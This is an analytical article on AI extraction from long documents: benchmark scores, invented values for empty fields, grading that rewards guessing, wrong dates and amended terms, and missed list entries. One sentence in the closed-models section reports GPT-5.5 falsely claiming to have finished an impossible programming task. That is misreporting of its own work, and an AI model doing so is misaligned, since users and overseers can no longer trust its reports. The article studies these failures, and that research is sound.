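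Following a chain of facts remains harder. In GraphWalks, the input is a long list of links between points in a network. One task, Parents, is to find every point that links directly to a given one. Another, BFS (breadth-first search), is to find the points reached after a certain number of steps, so one missed link can make every later step wrong. The blog Agentpedia reports results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on Parents but only 79.4 on BFS, nearly 12 points lower than its BFS score of 91.1 at 256,000 tokens.

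Anthropic has since changed what it reports. The long-context section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has only one test, in which the model rebuilds a computer program from its documentation and a compiled copy. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6 per cent, and some attempts filled the million-token window. This task is closer to a programmer's work than searching for a hidden sentence is, but the result is weak evidence of how well the model reads contracts.

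Two tests run by Artificial Analysis are closer to document work. The first, AA-LCR, asks questions that require reasoning across documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, such as comparing figures in company reports or tracking entities through legal papers. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 69.3 per cent. By November 2026, Kimi K3 had the best score, 88.7 per cent, according to *AA-LCR v1.1*. The firm revised the test in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Even the best model failed about one question in nine, at lengths that fill at most a tenth of a million-token window.

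The second test uses long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurers review. An answer passes only if it is complete and nothing in it contradicts the record. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* gives the following best scores, each from a different model:

| Measure | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and free of contradictions | 43.9% | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Complete | 64.8% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
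| Free of contradictions | 98.9% | GPT-6.2 Sol |

The leading models rarely contradict the record, but even the most thorough one omits something from more than a third of its answers. Length is only one possible reason. The relevant facts are scattered across many documents, and the model also has to judge which of them a complete answer needs. That judgment would be difficult even in a short file.

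## Why a model supplies a value that the document does not contain

Long-context tests mostly ask for facts that are in the text. But a company may use one schema for thousands of contracts, and some fields will have no answer in a given contract. The invented custody agreement, for example, does not state the length of the renewed term. A model can read the whole agreement and still return "one year" for that field instead of null.

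Models invent missing values for several reasons. A model can produce an answer in the right format without having the facts, and its training makes some values likely before it reads the document. The schema or the instructions may not allow null. Developers may also have tuned the model on tests where a correct guess earns a point but "I don't know" earns nothing.

### The right form without the facts

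A renewal term is nearly always a number followed by "months" or "years", so a model trained on many contracts can predict the form of the answer almost perfectly. But if the contract doesn't give the number, the model can only base it on the numbers in other contracts.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares spelling with birthdays to explain why models make some kinds of error more often than others. A model seldom misspells words because spelling follows patterns it can learn from examples. Since birthdays follow no pattern, a model that has read a million of them learns that a birthday is a day and a month, but not the birthday of someone it has never read about.

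In May 2025 the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. When asked about his doctoral dissertation, three chatbots each gave a different title and year. The titles were all plausible for a computer scientist, but every title and year was wrong.

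The paper also gives a mathematical version of the argument. Take a set of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false, and use the model to sort them: a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The researchers prove that a model which sorts badly must also write many false statements. For a base model, one that has learned from a large body of text but has had no further training as an assistant,

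error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid responses to a question and E is the number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text, and is usually small for base models.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose a model has no idea and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. The threshold is 1/E, or 1/364, so every date falls below it and counts as false. That is correct for the false half of the statements and incorrect for the true half, a sorting error of 50 per cent. In this case δ is zero, so the error rate must be at least

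2 × 0.5 − 2/364 ≈ 99.5%

The actual error rate of such a model is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent. A real model's training text contains some birthdays many times and others rarely. The paper's rule of thumb for this case is that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

These results are about facts that a model has to remember, whereas in extraction it has the document. But if the contract doesn't give the length of the renewed term, the model has no more basis for an answer than it would for a stranger's birthday. The mathematics shows that a model that answers anyway will often be wrong, but not that it has to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise responds "I don't know" never hallucinates.

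### Values that are likely in advance

Contract terms cluster around a few common lengths. Suppose 60 per cent of the renewal clauses in a base model's training text specify one year. The usual training objective pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in that text, so if a contract gave no renewal length, the model would write "one year" about 60 per cent of the time. If the software always picked the most likely answer, it would write "one year" every time.

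This kind of fabrication is harder to notice than the invented birthdays. DeepSeek-V3's three dates contradicted one another, so at least two had to be wrong. But a model that returns "one year" on every run appears to be reading the figure from the contract, and a lawyer who knows that one-year renewals are common may see no reason to check. Prior expectations can also lead a model to replace an unusual value that the contract does state, such as a cap on liability, with a more common one.

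### Fields that have to contain something

A schema that doesn't allow null can make a model invent a value where it would probably have returned null. Suppose a model is filling in the length of the renewed term and gives null a probability of 70 per cent, "one year" 15 per cent, "two years" 6 per cent and all other lengths 9 per cent. Null is the most likely output if the schema allows it, but if the schema requires a length, the most likely output is "one year".

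Now suppose the field is required and must contain a length of time. Software that enforces a schema while the model writes rules out any token that would break the format, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The probability of "one year" becomes

15 / (15 + 6 + 9) = 50%

If a contract doesn't state its length but the output format requires a date or number, the model will invent a length however well it reads the contract, because it has no correct entry to give. A free-text field would at least let it write "not stated".

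Instructions can have a similar effect even without enforcement. In one test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and counted how often models answered anyway. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.

Later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 that December, separates prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones. The reasoning versions of two models answered questions about missing images at these rates:

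| Model | Strict output requirements | Lenient output requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instructions over abstaining. The strict format explains only part of the deterioration, because GPT-5.2 also answered much more often than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient. GPT-5.1's rates were almost the same for strict and lenient prompts, so a strict format does not affect every model this way.

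This is close to a comparison between required fields and fields that may be null, although it concerns charts rather than contracts. It also resembles a failed upload, where the model receives the questions without the document. In ordinary use, GPT-5.2 had improved on GPT-5.1. OpenAI classed 1.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's responses in real ChatGPT conversations as deceptive, a category that includes made-up facts, down from 7.7 per cent. A company that looked only at the overall rate would have missed a sharp rise in the situation most like its own.

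### Grading that rewards guesses

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. If a model is asked for someone's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each response from 1 to 10, and the criteria suggest that an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer containing made-up facts.

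Kalai and colleagues argue that because developers use these benchmarks to compare and improve their models, the grading makes hallucinations persist through the later stages of training, which are partly meant to remove them. Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay credited to Claude, gives OpenAI's results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

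Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

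For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.) The expected scores are:

| Confidence in the answer | Right-or-wrong grading | Three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A model that is 60 per cent confident should answer under the first system and abstain under the second. On the SimpleQA results, a three-point penalty would give gpt-5-thinking-mini −56 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −201. Both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, but neither was answering under that rule. The researchers therefore want the threshold included in the question, so that a model can take it into account.

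### Objections to the scoring argument

Right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing less in extraction than in trivia, because null can be the right answer. Suppose a model assigns a 70 per cent probability to the contract giving no length for the renewed term and 20 per cent to a length of one year. If the answer key includes nulls, returning null has an expected score of 0.7, compared with 0.2 for "one year". Null is then the best response whenever absence is the most likely answer. The incentive to guess returns if a benchmark scores only the fields that have values, or if it contains so few nulls that a model gains little by learning to return them.

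The incentives also can't explain why models differ so much. GPT-5 answered far fewer questions about missing images than o3, although most of the leading benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. Developers can evidently train models to abstain despite the benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues accept that later training reduces some hallucinations, but describe further progress as an uphill battle. Their evidence is a proof about the best strategy and a survey of benchmarks, which is weaker than an experiment showing that models hallucinate less after a change in grading. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the group places much of the responsibility on tests that the whole industry uses.

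A threshold is useful only if a model can judge its own confidence. The paper reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well but the finished model's did not. The researchers leave open whether current models would answer more selectively as the stated threshold rose, though testers could check by comparing accuracy at different thresholds.

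A single penalty also treats all errors alike, although a wrong termination date may do far more harm than a wrong postal address. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm, but they consider that impractical for a general benchmark. A company with its own schema can do this more easily, because it can decide how serious an error in each field would be.

### The RIKER studies

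To measure fabrication, a tester must be certain that the document does not contain the value. Confirming this in a real contract takes careful reading, and the reader may miss something. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) avoids this problem by creating the facts before the documents. Its method, RIKER, starts with a database of invented people, properties, dates and amounts. Templates turn these into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, varying the wording and leaving out optional clauses. Software then checks each answer against the database, so the test needs neither human annotators nor a language model as judge.

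Some of the questions have no answer in the documents. They may be about a plausible name that appears nowhere, or a missing field, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The only correct response is "unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent. Roig counts every specific answer as a fabrication, so his measure is a false acceptance rate. That rate probably includes some wrong selections, since a model might answer with the pet deposit from another lease.

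The first study covered 33 models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) used more questions and tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered the questions eight times at each of four temperature settings, and the experiment used 172 billion tokens. Roig tested all 35 models with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000.

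The best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19 per cent of the unanswerable questions at 32,000 tokens. Most of the other leading models were between 5 and 7 per cent, and the median was about 25 per cent. These are best-case figures, because Roig reports each model at whichever temperature gave it the lowest rate. A selection of the results shows how far models diverged, with the last column giving the share of questions about facts in a single document that each model answered correctly:

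| Model | Fabrication, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 128,000 tokens | Fabrication, 200,000 tokens | Facts found, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested | 97.7% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.37% | 12.43% | not tested | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% | 94.6% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% | 94.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% | 96.7% |
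| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | not tested | 90.2% |

#### Longer inputs

All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more than 10 per cent of the time, and all had higher rates than at 32,000 tokens. However, these 11 included only two of the seven models that stayed below 10 per cent at the shortest length. GLM 4.5 wasn't tested at 200,000 tokens because it doesn't support inputs that long. The results therefore don't show that every good model would exceed 10 per cent at this length.

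One likely reason for the rise is that a longer collection contains more near matches. Collections in the first study ranged from 10 to 60 leases. In a longer collection, a model asked about a tenant who doesn't exist has more real tenants to confuse with the invented one, and more text to rule out before it can correctly answer "unknown".

Seven of the 26 models had lower fabrication rates at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, although most of the seven were weak models or improved only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 39.98 to 32.15 per cent and Granite 4.0 H Small's from 43.06 to 34.44 per cent, but both models lost about 10 points of overall accuracy. GLM 4.7's rate fell from 16.27 to 10.42 per cent, then rose to 46.73 per cent at 200,000 tokens, so a company that tested it only up to 128,000 would have missed the increase.

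In the first study, Qwen3 Next appeared to improve with length, from a rate of 40.9 per cent at 32,000 tokens to 9.6 per cent at 128,000. Roig attributed this to the small number of questions in the shorter test, which had 110, only about a tenth of them unanswerable. The second study supports his explanation. It used more questions, and the same model's rate at 32,000 tokens was 7.04 per cent. GLM 4.5 had a perfect score in the first study but not in the larger second one.

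#### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the most likely one. Developers often choose zero for extraction because it makes the output more repeatable, but it doesn't prevent fabrication. If a document gives no term, and the model assigns "one year" a probability of 55 per cent and null 45 per cent, it returns "one year" every time at temperature zero and 55 per cent of the time at temperature one. If the probabilities are reversed, it always returns null at temperature zero but fabricates a term 45 per cent of the time at temperature one.

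Roig compared four temperatures, from 0 to 1, in 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. Zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 47 per cent of them, nearly twice the 25 per cent expected if temperature made no difference. The figures therefore don't support his conclusion that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. He points to the 53 per cent of combinations in which one of the three higher settings did best, but chance alone would produce about 75 per cent.

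The stronger argument against temperature zero is that models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves and never finish. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14 per cent of its responses at temperature zero and 2 per cent at temperature one. In an extraction system, these failures would be omissions. At 32,000 tokens, most models rarely or never did this.

#### Finding facts and refusing to invent them

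GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts that were in the documents. When the documents did not contain the answer, GLM 4.5 Air invented one 3 per cent of the time and Llama almost 50 per cent. Roig therefore treats finding facts and not inventing them as separate abilities. A benchmark that tests only facts in the text would give these two models similar scores.

Finding facts and avoiding fabrication are related abilities, however. At 32,000 tokens, every model with a fabrication rate below 20 per cent also found at least 91 per cent of the facts. This would make sense if a model has to read well to recognise that a value is missing, but also needs training to return null when it is.

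A model's size did not reliably predict how often it fabricated. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had fabrication rates of 40, 50 and 27 per cent. All were far worse than Qwen3 Next, which has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. Roig infers that resistance to fabrication comes mainly from how developers train a model. The pattern fits that explanation, but he did not experiment with training.

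The hardware or software used to run a model may also affect how often it fabricates. At temperature zero, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 6.35 per cent of the time on Nvidia chips and 14.38 per cent on AMD chips. Roig suspects a difference in software versions, since the program that ran the models was about two months newer on the Nvidia servers. No other model showed a gap like this.

#### Limits of the studies

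The documents are synthetic, in English and of only three types. Templates make them more regular than real contracts, which have amendments, exceptions and badly drafted clauses. Some questions also tell the model to reply with only a number. If the unanswerable questions did too, part of the measured fabrication may come from the same pressure as in OpenAI's test with missing images.

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which develops AI for businesses. He notes that nobody had yet replicated the findings with a different method, and he has promised to release the data, including the models' raw answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

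### Closed models in 2026

The evidence on closed models is more scattered. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's test on real contracts, Gemini 3 Flash had a false acceptance rate of about 19 per cent, which is in the same range as the rates of the middling models in the RIKER studies. The tasks differ, however, because wrongly reporting that a clause exists is not the same as inventing a date or an amount.

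Newer versions do not always handle missing information better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations. It lists being worse at seeking context when information may be missing as one of GPT-5.4's main weaknesses. Hetzscholdt cites an outside test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of attempts.

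The low rate of contradictions in Artificial Analysis' test on medical records is encouraging, but the models could still have invented values, because an invented value may not contradict a record that lacks the real one. Li tested this more directly with faulty file conversions. When asked for a maximum pressure that a converter had dropped from a manual, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 never invented one, though this was only one question about one document.

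## Choosing the wrong date, party or amount from the document

When a text contains several possible values for a field, a model that answers wrongly often returns one of the other values instead of inventing one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave the small open model Qwen2.5-7B texts that repeatedly updated the same item, then asked for the latest value. In 331 of 333 failures, the model returned an earlier value. In the other two, it copied a value from elsewhere in the text.

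To catch a wrong date, name or amount taken from the document, a reviewer has to check what it refers to, not just that it appears there.

### Kinds of contract date

A contract can contain at least seven kinds of date, all in the same format:

| Date | Meaning | In the invented custody agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Signature date | A party signs; the parties may sign on different days | 12 March 2019 |
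| "As of" date | The date the contract gives itself, whenever the parties sign | None |
| Effective date | The contract takes effect | 1 April 2019 |
| Start of the term | The contract's duration begins, usually on the effective date | 1 April 2019 |
| Original agreement's date | A restated contract refers back to the version it replaces | None |
| Amendment date | The parties change the contract | 14 February 2022 |
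| End date | The term expires | Not stated, has to be calculated |

Real contracts are often less tidy. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) describe an eyewear licence made "as of" 24 August 1995. Its term began on 1 August that year, and the parties signed an addendum in March 1997. The contract doesn't define an effective date. When asked for one, a model gave both August dates and recommended that a lawyer decide between them.

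A database field that holds only one date would not allow that answer. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) includes an example schema in which the effective date is a required field in date format. For the eyewear licence, a model would have to choose one of the two dates, and the schema includes no rule for choosing.

The words next to a date are the simplest clue to its meaning, but they may be missing or vague. A signature block often has only "Date:" beside each name. Many contracts define a term such as "Effective Date" once and then use it without repeating the date. The definition can be indirect, such as "the date of the last signature below", so the model has to find the signatures and compare their dates.

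Cross-references cause similar problems. The three-year period in clause 2 of the custody agreement runs from the effective date, which appears only in clause 1. In *Time as Structure* (2026), two extraction systems counted three years from a date nearby in the text instead of from the contract's entry into force.

The model also has to work out which document prevails. Amendment No. 1 changes only the term, so the original agreement's effective date still stands. Some contracts have a clause that ranks their parts, so a master agreement may override a later order form.

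### Parties and amounts

A model must also distinguish between similar names, and between parties and the people who sign for them. The custody agreement calls Northmere Bank "the Custodian", and its funds have names that differ by one word. In the eyewear licence, KI Inc. can sign for "KI", apparently Kathy Ireland herself. Ireland signed individually and as the company's president, while Jason Winters signed only for The Sterling/Winters Co. A model that copies every name from the signature block would wrongly list Winters as a party, when the party is his company.

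The company holding a role can also change. If Northmere Bank transferred its duties to another bank, the original and current custodians would be different companies. A field labelled "custodian" would not specify which one the model should return.

A contract may state an annual fee, a total price, a minimum purchase and a cap on liability, all in dollars. In the Veterans Affairs review, the model sometimes took an irrelevant number from the page as the contract's value.

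Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, compared such fields on 24 public contracts that lawyers had labelled. Five leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read each contract in full. Their F1 scores covered these ranges:

| Field | Lowest and highest F1 |
|---|---|
| Parties | 0.97–0.98 |
| Effective date | 0.77–0.88 |
| End date | 0.69–0.83 |
| Date of signature | 0.62–0.74 |
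| Annual contract value | 0.25–0.48 |

The models did much better on parties than on dates, even though a party's name had to match exactly. A date counted as correct if either the answer or the supporting quotation matched the lawyers' label. But the scoring did not convert dates to a common format, so it may have rejected some correct ones. The scores also do not separate wrong selections from fabrications, omissions and, for annual values, calculation errors. The researchers work for Onit, which was testing its own model against the other five.

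### Values that an amendment replaces

An amendment adds a new value without removing the old one. A file with several amendments may contain one current end date and several former ones, all with similar wording around them.

Guo and colleagues suggest that old values can win by weight of numbers. Suppose the current date has an attention score of 6 and three former dates have scores of 5. Leaving aside the rest of the text, the softmax formula gives the current date a weight of

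403 / (403 + 3 × 148) ≈ 48%

The current date gets more attention than any single old date, but the old dates together get more than half. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the researchers could usually still detect the current one in its internal state, so the model had not lost the information.

Repeating an old value can make a model more likely to give it as the answer, even if the text describes it as out of date. Moving such a reminder closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of old-value answers from 14.8 to 36.7 per cent. GPT-4o gave no old values with the reminder in either position. Contract amendments often begin by reciting the terms they replace, so a weak model could make the same mistake with them.

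Stronger models also fail when the history is complicated enough. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 questions right and Claude got 18, though nine of Claude's responses hit a length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly. A contract with one amendment is far simpler than these logs, but one with thirteen amendments could require a model to track several successive changes in the same way.

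*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) found a similar pattern across many models. When asked for the latest value of an item, the models averaged 94 per cent accuracy if each item had three values and 3 per cent if it had 300. Of 9,753 errors, 56 per cent were earlier values of the right item, 42.5 per cent were failures to give any value, and only 0.2 per cent were values that appeared nowhere in the text. Contracts seldom have hundreds of versions, so the result with three values is more relevant to them.

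*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic test based on official rules, using 644 Bangladeshi customs documents, many of which amend earlier ones. With the source documents in the prompt, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions that named the relevant document. When a question gave only a date and the model had to work out which version applied, its score fell to 75.3 per cent, still the highest of the nine models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further, from 88.0 to 64.1 per cent.

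Models did worst when the prompt also contained a confident statement of the wrong version. None scored above 27.6 per cent, even though they also had the correct documents. Strict grading required both the right meaning and the right date, and the mixture of Bangla and English made the documents harder to read. Even so, pasting an old clause into a question about the current contract is risky.

### Error rates on 510 contracts

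In their study of the 510 CUAD contracts, Yadav and Gurugubelli also compared groups of the 41 clause types. The four models read each contract in full three times, which gave 249,252 results after some missing outputs. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as judge and marked these shares of the correctly detected clauses as wrong:

| Model | All clauses | Dates and periods | Names and governing law | Obligations and rights | Numerical terms |
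|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 29.5% | 36.0% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | 29.7% | 44.3% | 64.8% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 29.0% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 35.1% | 46.9% | 73.6% | 74.3% |

The 29 to 35 per cent for dates and periods covers six fields, only three of which are dates (agreement, effective and expiration). The others are the renewal term, the notice period and the length of a warranty, so the figure is not a rate of invented dates. The numerical terms are whole clauses, such as caps on liability and restrictions on prices, not just amounts of money.

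The judge also failed an answer for a single missing condition, which made long clauses harder to get right. Suppose a model has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each detail right. It would get a single date right 95 per cent of the time, but a clause with eight details only

0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

of the time. This could explain much of the gap between dates and obligations. Yadav and Gurugubelli also blame the models' expectations about common amounts, but they did not test this explanation.

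Enguehard and colleagues had lawyers divide an older Claude model's answers about contracts into separate points. Of the 1,287 points, 24 (about 2 per cent) were incorrect. But the lawyers listed another 857 points that the answers should have included, almost as many as the 901 that were both correct and relevant. If a missing point makes a whole answer wrong, answers with few false statements can have a high error rate.

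No human experts checked the judge's decisions, and its answer key was imperfect too, since Han and Jalagam report finding and correcting errors in CUAD. The ranking of clause types was the same in three repeated runs, but repeating the runs cannot show whether the judge is consistently too strict. It may be, because the rates for names and governing law were only 36 to 47 per cent, while the models tested by Lincoln and colleagues did well on parties.

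### Adding conditions and leaving them out

To capture the opposite tendencies of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B, which both had error rates of about 52 per cent, Yadav and Gurugubelli use a Risk Direction Index:

index = (% of errors that add a condition − % that omit one) / 100

A positive index means a model adds more conditions than it leaves out. GPT-5.2 added a condition in 21.0 per cent of its errors and omitted one in about 4.9 per cent, so its index was +0.161. Qwen added a condition in about 3.5 per cent of its errors and omitted one in 23.7 per cent, for an index of −0.202. Llama's index was −0.190 and Gemini's was −0.024.

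Clause 3 of the custody agreement provides for renewal unless a party gives 60 days' notice. An extraction that left out the notice condition would make renewal look automatic, and one that added a fee requirement would make it look harder than it is.

However, a condition marked as "added" may have been in the contract. The judge had the model's answer and the lawyers' annotation, but not the contract itself. The extraction prompt required all exceptions and cross-references, so a model could be marked wrong for adding a condition that was in the contract but that the lawyers had not highlighted.

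The index also leaves out errors about the scope of a clause, which were the majority, and whole clauses that a model invents or misses. Qwen reported 13.4 per cent of absent clauses as present and missed 10.8 per cent of those in the contracts, compared with 11.8 and 11.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. Qwen therefore invented slightly more whole clauses and missed slightly fewer, the opposite of what the index might suggest.

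### A debate between copies of a model

Yadav and Gurugubelli then tried to reduce errors by having one model, Gemma 4 26B, play several roles. It first extracted the clauses from 120 contracts. As a "Skeptic" it questioned each result, and as a "Supporter" it defended the result with quotations from the contract. If the Skeptic found that the extraction had picked the wrong clause, the system repeated the extraction.

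The debate lasted at most two rounds, and an "Arbiter" handled unresolved disagreements. A "Verifier" then searched the contract separately, and a "Judge" made the final decision. The system could add a clause only if the Verifier confirmed it and the debate ended in agreement. It could not delete a clause that the Verifier had found.

False detections fell by 45 per cent, from 524 to 287. The share of real clauses that the system missed also fell slightly, from 15.8 to 14.4 per cent, so the improvement did not come from simply reporting fewer clauses. But about half of the clauses it correctly detected still had wrong content, 641 compared with 642 before.

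The researchers think the Skeptic missed content errors because it was the same model that had made them. Another reason may be the questions it asked about dates and periods, which were whether the contract stated the value word for word, whether the unit was exact and whether the value might be a common one the model had assumed. If a model gave the amendment date as the effective date, the answer would pass all three checks. Only the Verifier's check against the field's definition would be likely to catch the error.

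It is also unclear how much the debate itself contributed. The Skeptic and Supporter agreed in 99.94 per cent of cases, and 88 per cent of debates ended after one round. The researchers tailored the questions to the errors they had measured, but did not compare the system with a general debate or with the Verifier alone. The separate search may account for much of the result.

### Dates on cheques

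Dates were among the easier fields in CUAD, but they were often the hardest in a study of bank cheques. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven systems extracted the payee, amount, date and bank from 750 synthetic images of cheques. Four of the five commercial systems did worst on the date. The fifth, Azure Content Understanding, did slightly worse on the payee than on the date.

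Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest date score of the five models, with an F1 of 0.47 compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the others. It returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones, a precision of 31 per cent. It found 41 per cent of the 750 true dates, but the paper gives its recall as 0.99. The scoring apparently counted a wrong date as a false positive without counting the true date as missed.

Claude returned 990 dates for 750 cheques, although the prompt asked for one per cheque. Patel and colleagues say that it copied every string that looked like a date. If it had copied every date accurately, the right one should nearly always have been among them, so some of the errors were probably misread digits. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a test of extraction from document images, treats misread digits and values in the wrong field as separate types of error, but the cheque results don't separate them.

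More detailed instructions raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on dates only slightly, from about 79 to 81 per cent. Further training on about 3,000 cheques helped much more, bringing two small Qwen models to F1 scores of about 0.96 on dates.

One of these models had learned to read dates on cheques like those in its training data, but it then got every date wrong on 400 Indian-style cheques from another collection. It returned the same invented date, "06/05/2024", for all of them. All the cheques in its training data were from 2024.

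### Why dates are easy in some documents and hard in others

Dates are easiest to extract when a document has few of them and labels each one clearly. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a small open model extracted data from structured ultrasound reports and was most accurate on dates, at 97.3 per cent. In a contract, the model may have to choose between several dates that all seem to mark the start of the agreement. A cheque has fewer dates to choose from, but the model has to read the digits from an image.

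The other fields in a test also affect how hard dates appear. In the CUAD results, dates and periods seem easy compared with obligations that have many conditions. On the cheques, commercial systems scored at least 0.98 for the bank, which was always one of three names, so dates seem hard by comparison.

Sometimes the error is in the answer key. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) describes a set of leases in which some end-date labels are dates and others are passages of text. One lease runs for nine years and two months from 1 January 2006, but its label is a clause instead of the end date. A model that correctly worked out the date would not match the label.

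## Missed entities and incomplete lists

Omissions become harder to avoid as lists get longer. The leading models that Lincoln and colleagues tested found nearly all the parties to a contract, but most contracts have only a few. The invented custody agreement covers three funds, but a similar agreement could cover 50, and a bankruptcy filing can name thousands of creditors. In the JPMorgan study of real custody agreements, gpt-3.5-turbo missed many of the parties when used unaided.

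### Searching, matching names and writing the list

A model can stop searching for an effective date once it has found the right sentence, but after finding one party it still has to check for others. If an amendment to the custody agreement added a fourth fund, neither the opening lines nor Schedule A would mention it, so the model would have to keep looking after finding a list that seemed complete. Software that cuts off the end of a document can remove such entries before the model sees them.

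Listing the parties correctly also requires matching the names that refer to the same one. "Northmere Bank", "Northmere Bank plc" and "the Custodian" may all be one bank, while "Halden Bond Fund" and "Halden Bond Fund II" would be two funds. If names are matched too loosely, the two funds are merged and one is lost, while overly strict matching can list the bank twice. When a list has one duplicate and one omission, the total is still correct, so a reviewer who only counts the entries could miss both errors.

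Finally, the model has to write out everything it has found. In JSON, the usual format for structured output, the model follows each list entry with either a comma, which continues the list, or a closing bracket, which ends it. A list that ends after 20 of 50 funds is still valid, so software that checks only the format won't detect that 30 are missing. Providers also limit the length of a response, usually to much less than the context window, so a model may be able to read a table that is too long for it to write out.

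### The chance of a complete list

Suppose a model has a 98 per cent chance of returning each fund in a schedule of 50, and that each fund is independent of the others. The chance that it returns all 50 is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

On average it returns 49 of the 50 funds, a recall of 98 per cent, yet almost two lists in three are incomplete. The chance of a complete list falls quickly as lists get longer:

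| Chance of returning each entry | 5 entries | 50 entries | 250 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 78% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% | almost 0 |

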